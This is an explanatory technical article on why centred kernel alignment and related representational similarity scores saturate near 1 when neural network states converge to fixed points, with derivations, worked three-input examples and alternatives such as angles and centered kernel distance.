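# Why CKA and similar representational similarity scores saturate at fixed points, and what they then cannot show about neural networks

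## What does CKA measure, and where do a network's representations settle?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs. A researcher shows both networks the same few thousand images or sentences, records the activity of their internal units, and checks whether inputs that sit close together in one network also sit close together in the other. The same check works on two layers of one network, or on one layer at two times. Researchers began using CKA to study neural networks in 2019, and it spread quickly. Williams (2025) reports in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that it had been cited more than 1,600 times.

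Some networks compute by repeatedly applying a single operation to their own internal state until it more or less stops changing. Suppose two such networks reach exactly the same final states for every input, but one takes 7 steps and the other takes 90. CKA between the final states is 1, the maximum, and any other similarity score would also be at its maximum, because the two tables of numbers being compared are identical. The score correctly reflects that the final states are the same, but it isn't evidence that the networks work in the same way, because the calculation doesn't include the number of steps or what happened during them.

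### From activations to a score

Running $n$ inputs through a network and recording the activations of $p$ units gives a representation matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per unit. Comparing two networks column by column rarely works, because they often have different numbers of units, and unit 12 in one need not correspond to unit 12 in the other. We can avoid this problem by first comparing the inputs with each other within each network. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ is the dot product between the activations for input $i$ and those for input $j$. This matrix is $n \times n$ however wide the network is, so the Gram matrices of two networks can be compared entry by entry.

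Centring means subtracting each unit's average over the inputs, so that only differences between inputs count. Applied to the Gram matrix, the same step is $K_c = HKH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) showed in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* that this step matters a good deal. In their example, some points lie at $(-1, 0)$ with the label $-1$ and the rest at $(1, 0)$ with the label $+1$. A straight line separates the two groups perfectly, so the similarities between points should match the similarities between labels. With centring, the alignment is 1 for any split of the points. Without centring, an even split gives only 0.707 if the kernel adds a constant to the dot product. On one of their five real datasets, the accuracy of the kernels they tried had a correlation of 0.95 with centred alignment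 and −0.45 with uncentred alignment.

The next ingredient is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced to detect whether two variables depend on each other. For two Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ over the same inputs it is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

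The trace multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. HSIC is therefore large when the pairs of inputs that are alike in one network are also alike in the other. With dot products as the measure of likeness, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. A later paper by Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, has $1/n^2$ in front instead. For CKA this makes no difference. CKA divides the HSIC of $K$ and $L$ by the geometric mean of two other values, the HSIC of $K$ with itself and that of $L$ with itself, and the constant cancels. With $\langle K_c, L_c\rangle_F$ for the sum of entry-by-entry products and $\|K_c\|_F$ for the square root of the sum of squared entries, what remains is

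$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\langle K_c, L_c\rangle_F}{\|K_c\|_F\,\|L_c\|_F}.$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a vector of $n^2$ numbers. A cosine barely changes near an angle of zero, so CKA flattens near 1. It cannot be negative, because neither matrix has negative eigenvalues. If every input produces the same activations in either representation, that centred matrix is zero. CKA is then undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

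Linear CKA is the version with dot products. For centred $X$ and $Y$ it simplifies to $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 / (\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F)$.

### Three inputs, by hand

Take three inputs and networks with a single unit each. The activations are $X = (-1, 0, 1)$ in one network and $Y = (-1, 0.3, 0.7)$ in the other. Both already average zero. The Gram matrices are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.3 & -0.7\\ -0.3 & 0.09 & 0.21\\ -0.7 & 0.21 & 0.49\end{pmatrix}.$$

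Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives $1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.89$. The matrices have lengths 2 and 1.58, so linear CKA is $2.89 / (2 \times 1.58) = 0.915$. Because each network has one unit, this is the squared correlation between $X$ and $Y$, and the correlation is 0.956.

The second network has moved the middle input three tenths of the way towards its right-hand neighbour and pulled that neighbour in by the same amount. This is a sizeable change to a set of three points, yet the score is still above 0.9. Without centring, adding 10 to every activation in both networks would give a cosine of 0.9994, because the shared offset dominates everything else.

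Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity measure, usually the Gaussian or RBF kernel, $k(x_i, x_j) = \exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. This kernel is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 0.8 times the median distance between inputs, the three-input example scores about 0.88. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) brought CKA to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default.

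### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating the activations does not change linear CKA. If $U$ is a rotation, a reflection, or a reordering of the units, then $(XU)(XU)^\top = XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so the Gram matrix is unchanged. Multiplying all activations by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies the Gram matrix by $\alpha^2$, which cancels in the ratio. RBF CKA depends only on distances, so rotation does not change it either. Uniform scaling leaves RBF CKA unchanged only when the bandwidth scales with the data, which is why Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ as a fraction of the median distance. Stretching some units and not others generally changes both linear and RBF CKA.

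That last property is the main reason they preferred CKA to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the leading method until then. CCA looks for weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible, and its score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activations have full rank, any index with this invariance gives the same score for every representation. CKA avoids the problem because it gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more.

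As a sanity check, they also trained ten copies of a convolutional image network from different random starting weights and used each index to match every layer with its counterpart in the other copies. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while five variants of CCA found it between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. The gap probably doesn't hold for every kind of network. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all the indexes did reasonably well, and one CCA variant was among the best.

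Neuroscientists have long used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares tables of distances between inputs instead of tables of dot products. Williams proved that RSA gives the same score as CKA if it includes the centring step and compares the tables by their cosine. Linear CKA then corresponds to RSA with squared Euclidean distances. Any problem with CKA at a fixed point therefore also affects this form of RSA.

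### Fixed points and the networks that have them

An update rule $F$ takes a state $h_t$ and an input $x$ to the next state, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x)$. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the rule leaves unchanged, so $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. The trajectory is the sequence of states from first to last, and the transient is the part before the state settles.

Simulated networks seldom reach a fixed point exactly, so researchers accept states that hardly move. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) finds these states by minimising the squared distance between $h$ and $F(h, 0)$ from many starting states. Researchers choose how much movement to allow. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring the dynamics behind neural recordings, uses a speed tolerance of $10^{-15}$ for a network trained on a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from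 the motor cortex.

Three families of network matter here. Recurrent networks read a sequence item by item and update their state with each item. Because the input keeps changing, researchers usually hold it constant when they look for fixed points; *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) sets it to zero. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) introduced in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, use the fixed point itself as the output. They solve $z^* = f(z^*; x)$ with any root-finding method, and the path the solver takes doesn't matter. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) note in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* that if $f$ is iterated instead, the number of steps depends on the difficulty of the input and on the contraction rate, the factor by which the distance to the fixed point shrinks at each step. Looped transformers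 are language models that repeatedly apply the same block of layers to their hidden state. Many have ordinary layers before the loop (the prelude) and after it (the coda), and many feed the original input back in on every pass (input injection).

Not all looped transformers settle. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 passes on 256 school maths questions and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted Llama quickly approached a fixed point, while Ouro, which has no input injection, kept drifting. Blayney and colleagues also proved that when the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches its own. These fixed points can differ, so the state may repeat the same cycle through the layers on every pass. A CKA test for settling therefore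 has to compare a layer with itself one pass later, because two different layers of a fully settled model can score well below 1.

Even in a model that does settle, the tokens (words or pieces of words) settle at different times. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, tracked a small looped model and counted a token as still changing if its predicted next-word distribution changed by more than a small threshold from one pass to the next. The median token had settled by about the sixth pass. Roughly 10% of tokens were still changing at the eighth pass, the average depth in training, and 0.1% at the sixteenth. Whitespace settled earliest and content words last. This is one model from one training run, but Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, found the same unevenness in the much larger Huginn. A representation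 matrix with one row per token, taken at pass eight, would therefore mix settled rows with rows that are still changing.

Huang and colleagues are interested in fixed points for a practical reason. The fixed-point equation depends only on the endpoint, not on the path to it, so a model near a fixed point should be able to discard what it stored on earlier passes and keep only what it stored on the last. Discarding the earlier passes cut accuracy on school maths questions from 50.6% to 21.2% in 1.6-billion-parameter models that had always trained with the same number of passes and did not settle. Models whose training had pushed them towards fixed points lost very little accuracy.

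Whether a state has settled can depend on whether its length counts. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a looped model in which the direction of the state settles while its length keeps growing. The layers in that model rescale their input before using it, so the growth doesn't affect them, and the paper reasonably treats the direction as the state. Linear CKA would also show the representation as settled if all rows of the representation matrix grew by the same factor, but otherwise it might not. Blayney and colleagues describe a more misleading case. In some untrained models without input injection, the state grows so large that each pass barely changes its direction, and the cosine between states falsely suggests convergence.

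### Three things called convergence

So far, convergence has meant that a network's state settles over processing steps while its weights stay fixed. Something similar can happen across the layers of an ordinary deep network, where each layer applies a different rule. Kornblith and colleagues built an image network with eight times the usual depth and found that more than half of its layers scored as very similar to the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer stopped gaining accuracy less than halfway through the network. The high scores here correctly indicated that the later layers were doing almost nothing.

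Representations also settle over training. Here the state is the set of weights, the update rule is one step of the training algorithm, and a fixed point is a set of weights that further training does not change. Once the weights stop changing, so does the representation of any given input. Training steps are separate from the steps a network takes to process an input, so a fully trained network can still need 90 steps to process a sentence.

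People also use the word when different networks come to resemble each other. The best-known claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks get larger, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, dispute part of the evidence. They shuffled the rows of one representation matrix, so that inputs no longer matched, and found that similarity scores such as CKA stay above zero and rise with the width of the network relative to the number of inputs. After they corrected for this and for reporting the best match among many pairs of layers, most of the trend in global scores such as CKA disappeared, though agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained. In either case, this is not movement towards a fixed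 point, because no update rule turns a small trained network into a large one.

A score saturates when it is so close to its maximum that real differences no longer visibly change it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found this in 64 small looped transformers trained to perfect accuracy on two toy tasks: tracking whether a string holds an odd number of ones, and adding one to a binary number. On inputs longer than those in training, the models ranged from complete failure to complete success. Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish the stronger models from the weaker ones using measurements near the end of the loop. Skipping a single pass changed none of the correct answers in any of the 50 models with enough cases to check. The cosine between successive hidden states, a close relative of CKA, had at most a weak correlation with success on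 longer inputs, as did the similarity of attention patterns. The models had settled before the loop ended, so each of these measurements compared a state with a near-copy of itself.

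## Why does the score flatten near 1 as representations converge?

Zhang and colleagues compared each state with a near-copy of itself, so scores close to 1 were correct. But CKA barely registers small differences. When two representations are similar, the gap between CKA and 1, called the "shortfall" here, shrinks roughly with the square of the difference between them. A difference ten times smaller therefore leaves a shortfall about a hundred times smaller.

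### A small turn barely changes a cosine

Let $X$ be the centred representation matrix at the fixed point, and let $Y = X + E$ be a nearby one, also centred. Multiplying out $YY^\top$ shows that the centred Gram matrix has moved from $K_c$ to $K_c + \Delta$, where

$$\Delta = XE^\top + EX^\top + EE^\top.$$

When $E$ halves, the first two terms also halve, and the last term, which is already tiny, falls to a quarter of its size. The Gram matrix therefore changes roughly in proportion to a small difference between the representations, so the flattening does not arise at this step.

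The flattening comes from the cosine. Part of $\Delta$ points in the same direction as $K_c$ and only makes it longer or shorter, which a cosine ignores. The remaining part, $\Delta_\perp$, is at right angles to $K_c$ and turns it through an angle $\theta$ of about $\|\Delta_\perp\|_F / \|K_c\|_F$. For small angles $\cos\theta \approx 1 - \theta^2/2$, so

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\|\Delta_\perp\|_F^2}{2\,\|K_c\|_F^2}.$$

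If $e$ is the size of the difference, $\Delta_\perp$ is at most proportional to $e$, and the shortfall is at most proportional to $e^2$. The shortfall can be smaller, and it is exactly zero if $E$ only rotates the activations or scales them all by one factor.

The derivation divides by $\|K_c\|_F$, so the centred Gram matrix at the limit must not be zero. The matrix is zero when every input ends in the same state, and the square law then fails.

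The numerator and denominator of CKA have the same first-order term. These terms cancel, so the score deviates from 1 only at second order. This result is elementary, and many people have probably worked it out for themselves. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a paper on how the instructions placed before a user's message change a language model's computation, contains an explicit proof that expands the numerator and denominator separately.

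Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove a looser bound in *POUR*, where they use CKA to check whether an image classifier made to forget a class has also lost it from its internal representation. One of their lemmas covers a network whose units are stretched unevenly, by factors that differ by less than $1 + \varepsilon$, and bounds the change in CKA by a multiple of $\varepsilon$. The bound is correct, but the actual change can be much smaller. If two uncorrelated units have equal variance and one is stretched by 10%, CKA falls short of 1 by about 0.0045, which is close to $\varepsilon^2/2$ and far below $\varepsilon$. Le and colleagues count this insensitivity as a virtue, because networks trained from different random starts differ by such stretches anyway. It does suit their purpose, but it makes CKA harder to use for following a state into its fixed point.

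The square law requires the difference to be small in the activations themselves. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA is not guaranteed to approach 1 even when two networks agree ever more closely under a weaker notion of alignment and represent the same one-step function. Rescaled, duplicated or redundant units can keep their Gram matrices different. The square law is therefore most useful for comparing a network with itself at another step, where both activation tables have the same columns.

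The three-input example makes the rate easy to check. Keep $X = (-1, 0, 1)$ and let $Y = X + d\,(0, 0.3, -0.3)$, so that $d = 1$ gives the earlier case. Working through the algebra gives

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{0.27\,d^2}{4 - 1.2\,d + 0.36\,d^2}.$$

For $d = 1$, $1/2$ and $1/4$, CKA falls short of 1 by 0.0854, 0.0193 and 0.0045. Halving $d$ divides the shortfall by a little more than four, and this factor approaches four as $d$ shrinks. At $d = 0.01$ CKA is 0.999993, but the curve would look flat on a graph with an axis from 0 to 1 long before $d$ got that small.

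### Slow looks the same as settled

In the simplest case, each step near a fixed point multiplies the remaining distance by the contraction rate $r$. The representation at step $t$ is then $X_t = X^* + r^t V$, where $X^*$ is the fixed point and $V$ is the initial displacement. The similarity score between $X_t$ and $X^*$ falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to the squared distance, so this gap shrinks as $r^{2t}$.

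Researchers often don't have the final state, so they compare each step with the next. The difference between $X_t$ and $X_{t+1}$ is $(1 - r)\,r^t V$, so the score's shortfall from 1 shrinks in proportion to $(1 - r)^2\, r^{2t}$. The extra factor $(1 - r)^2$ matters little when $r = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, but it drops to 0.0001 when $r = 0.99$.

Here are the shortfalls for the three-input example, with $X^* = (-1, 0, 1)$ and $V = (0, 0.3, -0.3)$:

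| States compared | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 and the fixed point | 0.0854 | 0.0854 |
| Step 0 and step 1 | 0.0245 | 0.000011 |
| Step 10 and the fixed point | 0.00000006 | 0.0688 |
| Step 10 and step 11 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000086 |
| Step 100 and the fixed point | under 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.0100 |
| Step 100 and step 101 | under 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.0000011 |

If we treat a state as settled once consecutive steps score above 0.999, the slow system qualifies at its first step, with 99% of the distance left to go. Its score at that step is 0.99999, which the fast system doesn't reach until its seventh step, when less than 1% of the distance remains. Someone who saw only the consecutive scores would conclude that the slow system had settled first.

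There are two ways to reduce the confusion. One is to compare states further apart. With a gap of $k$ steps, the extra factor becomes $(1 - r^k)^2$, which is about 0.4 for $r = 0.99$ and $k = 100$. The other is to estimate $r$ from the rate at which the consecutive shortfalls decline, then divide the shortfall by $(1 - r)^2$. In the slow example, the shortfall drops from 0.0000108 to 0.0000086 over ten steps, which implies $r \approx 0.988$ and a shortfall against the fixed point of 0.064, close to the true 0.069. But this method assumes a single contraction rate, and a little noise would make the estimate unreliable because it depends on the ratio of two very small numbers.

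Scores between consecutive steps can approach 1 even when no fixed point exists. For example, a single unit's centred activations over three inputs could turn through an angle of $1/t$ radians at step $t$. At step 100, the CKA between consecutive steps is 0.9999, and it keeps rising. But the angles $1/t$ add up without limit, so the activations never stop turning. By about step 480, their CKA with the activations at step 100 has fallen to zero.

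The same arithmetic applies to the layers of an ordinary network. If a change in one direction is spread evenly over ten layers, each consecutive pair has roughly a hundredth of the total shortfall. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*. Their method finds the layer at which an image network stops extracting features and starts classifying, then replaces everything after it with a small classifier. They checked whether CKA between neighbouring layers dipped at that layer. It did in ResNets, where they compared whole blocks of layers. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images, the lowest values were at blocks 6 and 7, and the method cut the network at block 7.4 on average. In plainer networks, where they compared single layers, the lowest value was often somewhere else. They note that the scores were often uniformly high, which makes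 a local minimum weak evidence, and that differences have room to accumulate across a block. The square law would predict this, although they didn't test it as an explanation.

### A Gaussian kernel changes the constant

With a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, a small change in the activations still changes the Gram matrix proportionally, and the score is still a cosine, so its shortfall from 1 shrinks as the square of the difference between the representations. The bandwidth affects the size of that shortfall for a given difference, and very small or very large bandwidths have additional effects.

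When the bandwidth $\sigma$ is large compared with the distances between inputs, $\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ is close to $1 - \|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Centring removes the constant 1. The squared distance equals $\|x_i\|^2 + \|x_j\|^2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x_j$, and centring also removes the first two terms, because each depends on only one input. This leaves only the dot product, times a constant that cancels in the CKA ratio. Alvarez proves in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sigma^2$.

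Alvarez also works out how large the bandwidth $\sigma$ must be for Gaussian CKA to approximate linear CKA. Let $\rho$ be the greatest distance between any two inputs divided by the median distance, using the representation where this ratio is higher. With $\sigma$ in units of the median distance, the error is at most a constant times $(\rho/\sigma)^2$. In high-dimensional spaces, distances between points tend to be nearly equal and $\rho$ is close to 1, so a bandwidth of a few median distances already gives a score very close to linear CKA. This may partly explain why Kornblith and colleagues saw so little difference between the two versions. Centring is essential here too. Alvarez gives an example with two inputs and no centring, where the linear score is 0.80 and the Gaussian score is 1 at every bandwidth.

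A vanishing bandwidth is much worse. Every input then has a similarity of 1 with itself and almost 0 with every other input, so the Gram matrix approaches the identity matrix whatever the activations are. Two identity matrices have a CKA of 1, so the standard score also saturates here, approaching 1 for any two sets of distinct points whether or not the representations have converged. This includes two unrelated networks, or one network compared with a shuffled copy of itself.

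In the three-input example with $d = 1$, Gaussian CKA is 0.914 at a bandwidth of 3 median distances, almost the same as the linear score of 0.915. It falls to 0.876 at 0.8 median distances and 0.846 at 0.4, then rises to 0.975 at 0.2 and 0.99998 at 0.1. A bandwidth of 0.4 nearly doubles the gap between the score and 1, from 0.085 with linear CKA to 0.154, but a bandwidth of 0.1 nearly eliminates it. Tuning the bandwidth can therefore make CKA somewhat more sensitive, but anyone who reports a high Gaussian score should give the bandwidth and check that unrelated representations score low at the same setting.

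The standard score automatically approaches 1 as the bandwidth shrinks to zero because of the Gram matrix's diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Sciandra and colleagues use a corrected version of HSIC that first sets the diagonals to zero. The resulting score isn't automatically 1, but it isn't useful at a vanishing bandwidth either, because it becomes a ratio of vanishing numbers that depends on whichever few pairs of inputs are closest.

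### A slow minority disappears in the average

So far we have assumed that every input approaches its fixed point at the same rate. In practice some inputs converge more slowly, like the tenth of tokens that were still changing at the eighth pass in Logan's looped model. CKA adds up products over all pairs of inputs, and a few slow inputs contribute little to the sum.

A simple case shows how little. Suppose there are many more inputs than units, and the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A fraction $f$ of the inputs is still displaced in random directions, by $e$ times the typical distance of an input from the average, and the rest have arrived. Then

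$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{1 + f e^2}, \qquad \text{so for small } f e^2 \quad 1 - \mathrm{CKA} \approx f e^2.$$

If a tenth of the inputs are displaced by $e = 0.3$, CKA is 0.991. If one input in a hundred is displaced by $e = 1$, which is as far as a typical input is from the average, CKA is 0.99. It is also 0.99 if every input is displaced by $e = 0.1$. The network may have no usable answer yet for the 1% of inputs displaced by $e = 1$, but it is close to done with all of its inputs when each is displaced by only $e = 0.1$.

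A single cosine between the two centred Gram matrices hides the difference between these cases, but comparing the matrices row by row reveals it, because each row holds one input's similarities to all the others. If one input in a hundred is displaced by $e = 1$, the cosine is about 0.71 for a displaced input's row and about 0.995 for the other rows. If every input is displaced by $e = 0.1$, all rows score about the same.

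Each entry of a linear Gram matrix grows with the lengths of the two activations it compares, so a few inputs with very large activations can dominate the score. If those activations have stopped changing, CKA will be near 1 even if the activations for most inputs are still changing.

### Is it only a matter of scale?

The flattening is to a large extent a problem of plotting scale. A score of 0.999993 still differs from 1, and if the interesting differences are in the sixth decimal place, we should plot the score at that scale. Several rescalings make small differences visible again, and the table shows two of them for the three-input example. The last column is an unnormalised distance between the Gram matrices, explained below.

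| $d$ | CKA | Shortfall | Angle | Centered Kernel Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.915 | 0.0854 | 23.9° | 0.282 |
| 1/2 | 0.981 | 0.0193 | 11.3° | 0.149 |
| 1/4 | 0.995 | 0.0045 | 5.5° | 0.077 |

If the shortfall of CKA from 1, measured against the final state, falls as $r^{2t}$, its logarithm falls along a straight line with slope $2\log r$. The shortfall drops tenfold every 1.7 steps for $r = 0.5$ and every 115 steps for $r = 0.99$. Plotting the logarithm therefore clearly separates the two systems, even though both curves look flat on an ordinary axis once CKA is above 0.99. The slope gives the contraction rate, but measuring it requires a record of the intermediate steps. The two final states alone are not enough. If they are identical, the shortfall is zero and has no logarithm.

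A poorly chosen reference state can make slow convergence look rapid. If the slow system stops at step 100 and the researcher treats that last state as the fixed point, the shortfall at step 90 comes out about a hundred times too small, and the curve drops steeply towards the end of the recording only because of this choice.

Rounding also sets a limit, and it arrives sooner than one might expect. Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, and double-precision numbers about $10^{-16}$. In the example with $r = 0.5$, the computed CKA therefore becomes exactly 1 after about 10 steps in single precision and 25 in double precision. The activations themselves go on changing by recordable amounts for about twice as many steps. Squaring has used up half of the available digits. Most of them can be recovered by not subtracting from 1 at all, since

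$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|_F} - \frac{L_c}{\|L_c\|_F} \right\|_F^2.$$

Computing the right-hand side takes the small differences entry by entry and squares them afterwards.

Noise in the activations is harder to avoid. If two recordings of the same settled state each contain independent noise of 1% of the typical distance from the average, the simple model above puts the score about 0.0002 below 1. The logarithmic curve levels off at that shortfall, whether or not the underlying state is still moving. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong enough irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or lower, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the noiseless representation occupies and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions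 and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.1.

Taking $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$ recovers the angle whose cosine is CKA. When this angle is small, it is proportional to the difference $e$, so it halves when the difference halves. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which makes comparing consecutive states more useful, because the angle between an early and a late state cannot exceed the sum of the angles between consecutive states along the way. For the arrangement that turns by $1/t$, that sum grows without limit, which is a sign that the state may not be settling.

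Converting CKA to an angle makes it less likely that slow change will be mistaken for convergence, but the mistake is still possible. The angle between consecutive steps has a factor of $1 - r$ instead of $(1 - r)^2$. At $r = 0.99$, the first step turns the Gram matrix by only 0.27°, although nearly all of the 23.9° remains. The conversion also magnifies errors. An error of 0.0001 in a CKA near 1 becomes an angle of about 0.8°, so a graph of angles can show movement where there is only noise.

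**The distance between Gram matrices.** The remaining option is to drop the division by the lengths and measure how far apart the two matrices are. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study this quantity, which they abbreviate to CKD. For $n$ inputs and networks with $p$ and $q$ units, its square is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\left\| \frac{K_c}{p} - \frac{L_c}{q} \right\|_F^2.$$

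CKD falls in proportion to the difference, as the angle does, but unlike the angle it also registers changes in overall scale. This is useful when a state really is growing or shrinking, which CKA would not detect. But in the model from *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, the state keeps growing after its direction has settled, and CKD would keep registering growth that doesn't affect later layers. Xiong and colleagues list the sensitivity to scale as a limitation and say they aren't promoting CKD over other measures.

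Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025) faced the same choice between a distance and a cosine in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*. Diffusion models generate images by reversing a process that gradually adds noise, and the paper detects when two classes of image become statistically indistinguishable as the noise builds up. It proves that the distance between the classes' covariance matrices and 1 minus their cosine go to zero together, provided that the lengths of the matrices stay away from zero and converge to the same value. Ramachandran and colleagues prefer to threshold the distance because it is often more stable and takes less computation. The two quantities approach zero at different speeds, which the theorem does not cover. For matrices of equal length, a cosine threshold of 0.999 is met once the distance falls to about 4.5% of that length.

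CKD also has a statistical advantage over CKA. Researchers usually want to know about all the inputs a network might receive, but they have only a sample, and in brain recordings they have only a sample of the neurons as well. Xiong and colleagues prove that squared CKD has an unbiased estimator, meaning a formula that gives the right answer on average for every underlying pair of systems, and that CKA has none. They also bound the variance of the squared CKD estimator by a constant times $\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q$. The first term vanishes as the representations converge, so the estimates become more precise.

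The second term remains, and it is the one that matters near a fixed point. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units in each network, $\epsilon$ is 0.003, so the squared distance may be uncertain by about 0.003 times a constant. The distance can therefore be hard to tell from zero until it reaches roughly 0.05. This is an upper bound, so actual errors can be smaller. Still, Xiong and colleagues warn that bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate error by resampling the data, is unreliable when CKD is at or near zero, and they recommend other methods in that range, such as a permutation test.

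Much of this statistical machinery is unnecessary, and even harmful, for comparing two steps of the same artificial network. The unbiased estimator assumes that the two sets of units are independent samples, but two steps share the same units. If their states are identical, the estimated squared distance will typically be slightly negative, while the plain formula above correctly gives exactly zero. Since a researcher can record every unit of an artificial network, only the choice of inputs and the precision of the arithmetic limit the measurement.

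## What does the score hide when different inputs end in the same state?

Under some update rules, every input settles in the same state, and the square law fails. Other rules send all inputs of the same class to the same state, so the centred Gram matrix is nonzero but contains little besides the class labels. CKA can be exactly 1 in both cases, even though the states have lost most or all of what distinguished the inputs.

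### Every input drifts to one state

Suppose that the state for input $x$ at step $t$ is

$$h_t(x) = h^* + r^t\,a(x)\,v.$$

The fixed point $h^*$ is the same for every input, $v$ is a fixed direction, $a(x)$ is how far along $v$ the input starts, and $r$ is the contraction rate. Centring removes $h^*$, because it appears in every row. If $a$ is the column of values $a(x)$ with their average subtracted, the centred Gram matrix is

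$$K_t = r^{2t}\,\|v\|^2\,a a^\top.$$

Only the factor $r^{2t}$ changes from step to step, and it cancels in the CKA ratio, so the score between any two steps is exactly 1. With $r = 0.5$, the distances between inputs are about a million times smaller at step 20 than at step 0, but CKA between those steps is still 1. In the limit, $K_t$ is zero and the formula gives 0/0.

On a computer, the score reaches 0/0 sooner than it would in exact arithmetic. If the entries of $h^*$ and the initial differences between inputs are all around 1, the differences become too small for single precision after about 24 steps at $r = 0.5$. From then on, the recorded states either are identical, which leaves the score undefined, or differ only by rounding errors, which make it arbitrary. Code that adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero will instead return a value near 0. A plot of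 CKA can therefore stay at 1 for many steps and then suddenly drop, even though the update rule has not changed.

A Gaussian kernel doesn't help if its bandwidth is a fraction of the median distance, as in Kornblith and colleagues' work. All distances, including the median, shrink as $r^t$, so the ratios in the exponent and the kernel matrix stay the same, and CKA is again exactly 1. A fixed bandwidth does slightly better. For three inputs with $a = (-1, 0, 1)$, $v$ of length 1 and a bandwidth of 0.8, the score between step 0 and a late step approaches 0.92. It never goes lower, however close together the inputs get, because the Gaussian kernel turns into the linear one at small distances.

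In real networks, some directions usually contract faster than others. Suppose two uncorrelated directions start with equal variance and are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.5 at each step. The second soon becomes negligible relative to the first, and CKA between step 0 and a late step falls to 0.71. CKA between consecutive steps starts at 0.88 and reaches 0.999998 by step 5. These scores reflect the change in the directions' relative size, but not the fact that both are shrinking toward zero.

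The unnormalised distance that Xiong and colleagues study detects the shrinkage between an early and a late step. But between consecutive steps it falls to zero, whether the inputs end in the same state or in well-separated ones.

### Networks that receive the input only once

If the input $x$ enters a linear rule with one unit at every step, as in $h_{t+1} = r h_t + b x$ with $|r| < 1$, the state settles at $bx/(1-r)$, which differs between inputs. If the input only sets the starting state and the rule is $h_{t+1} = r h_t$, the state goes to zero for every input.

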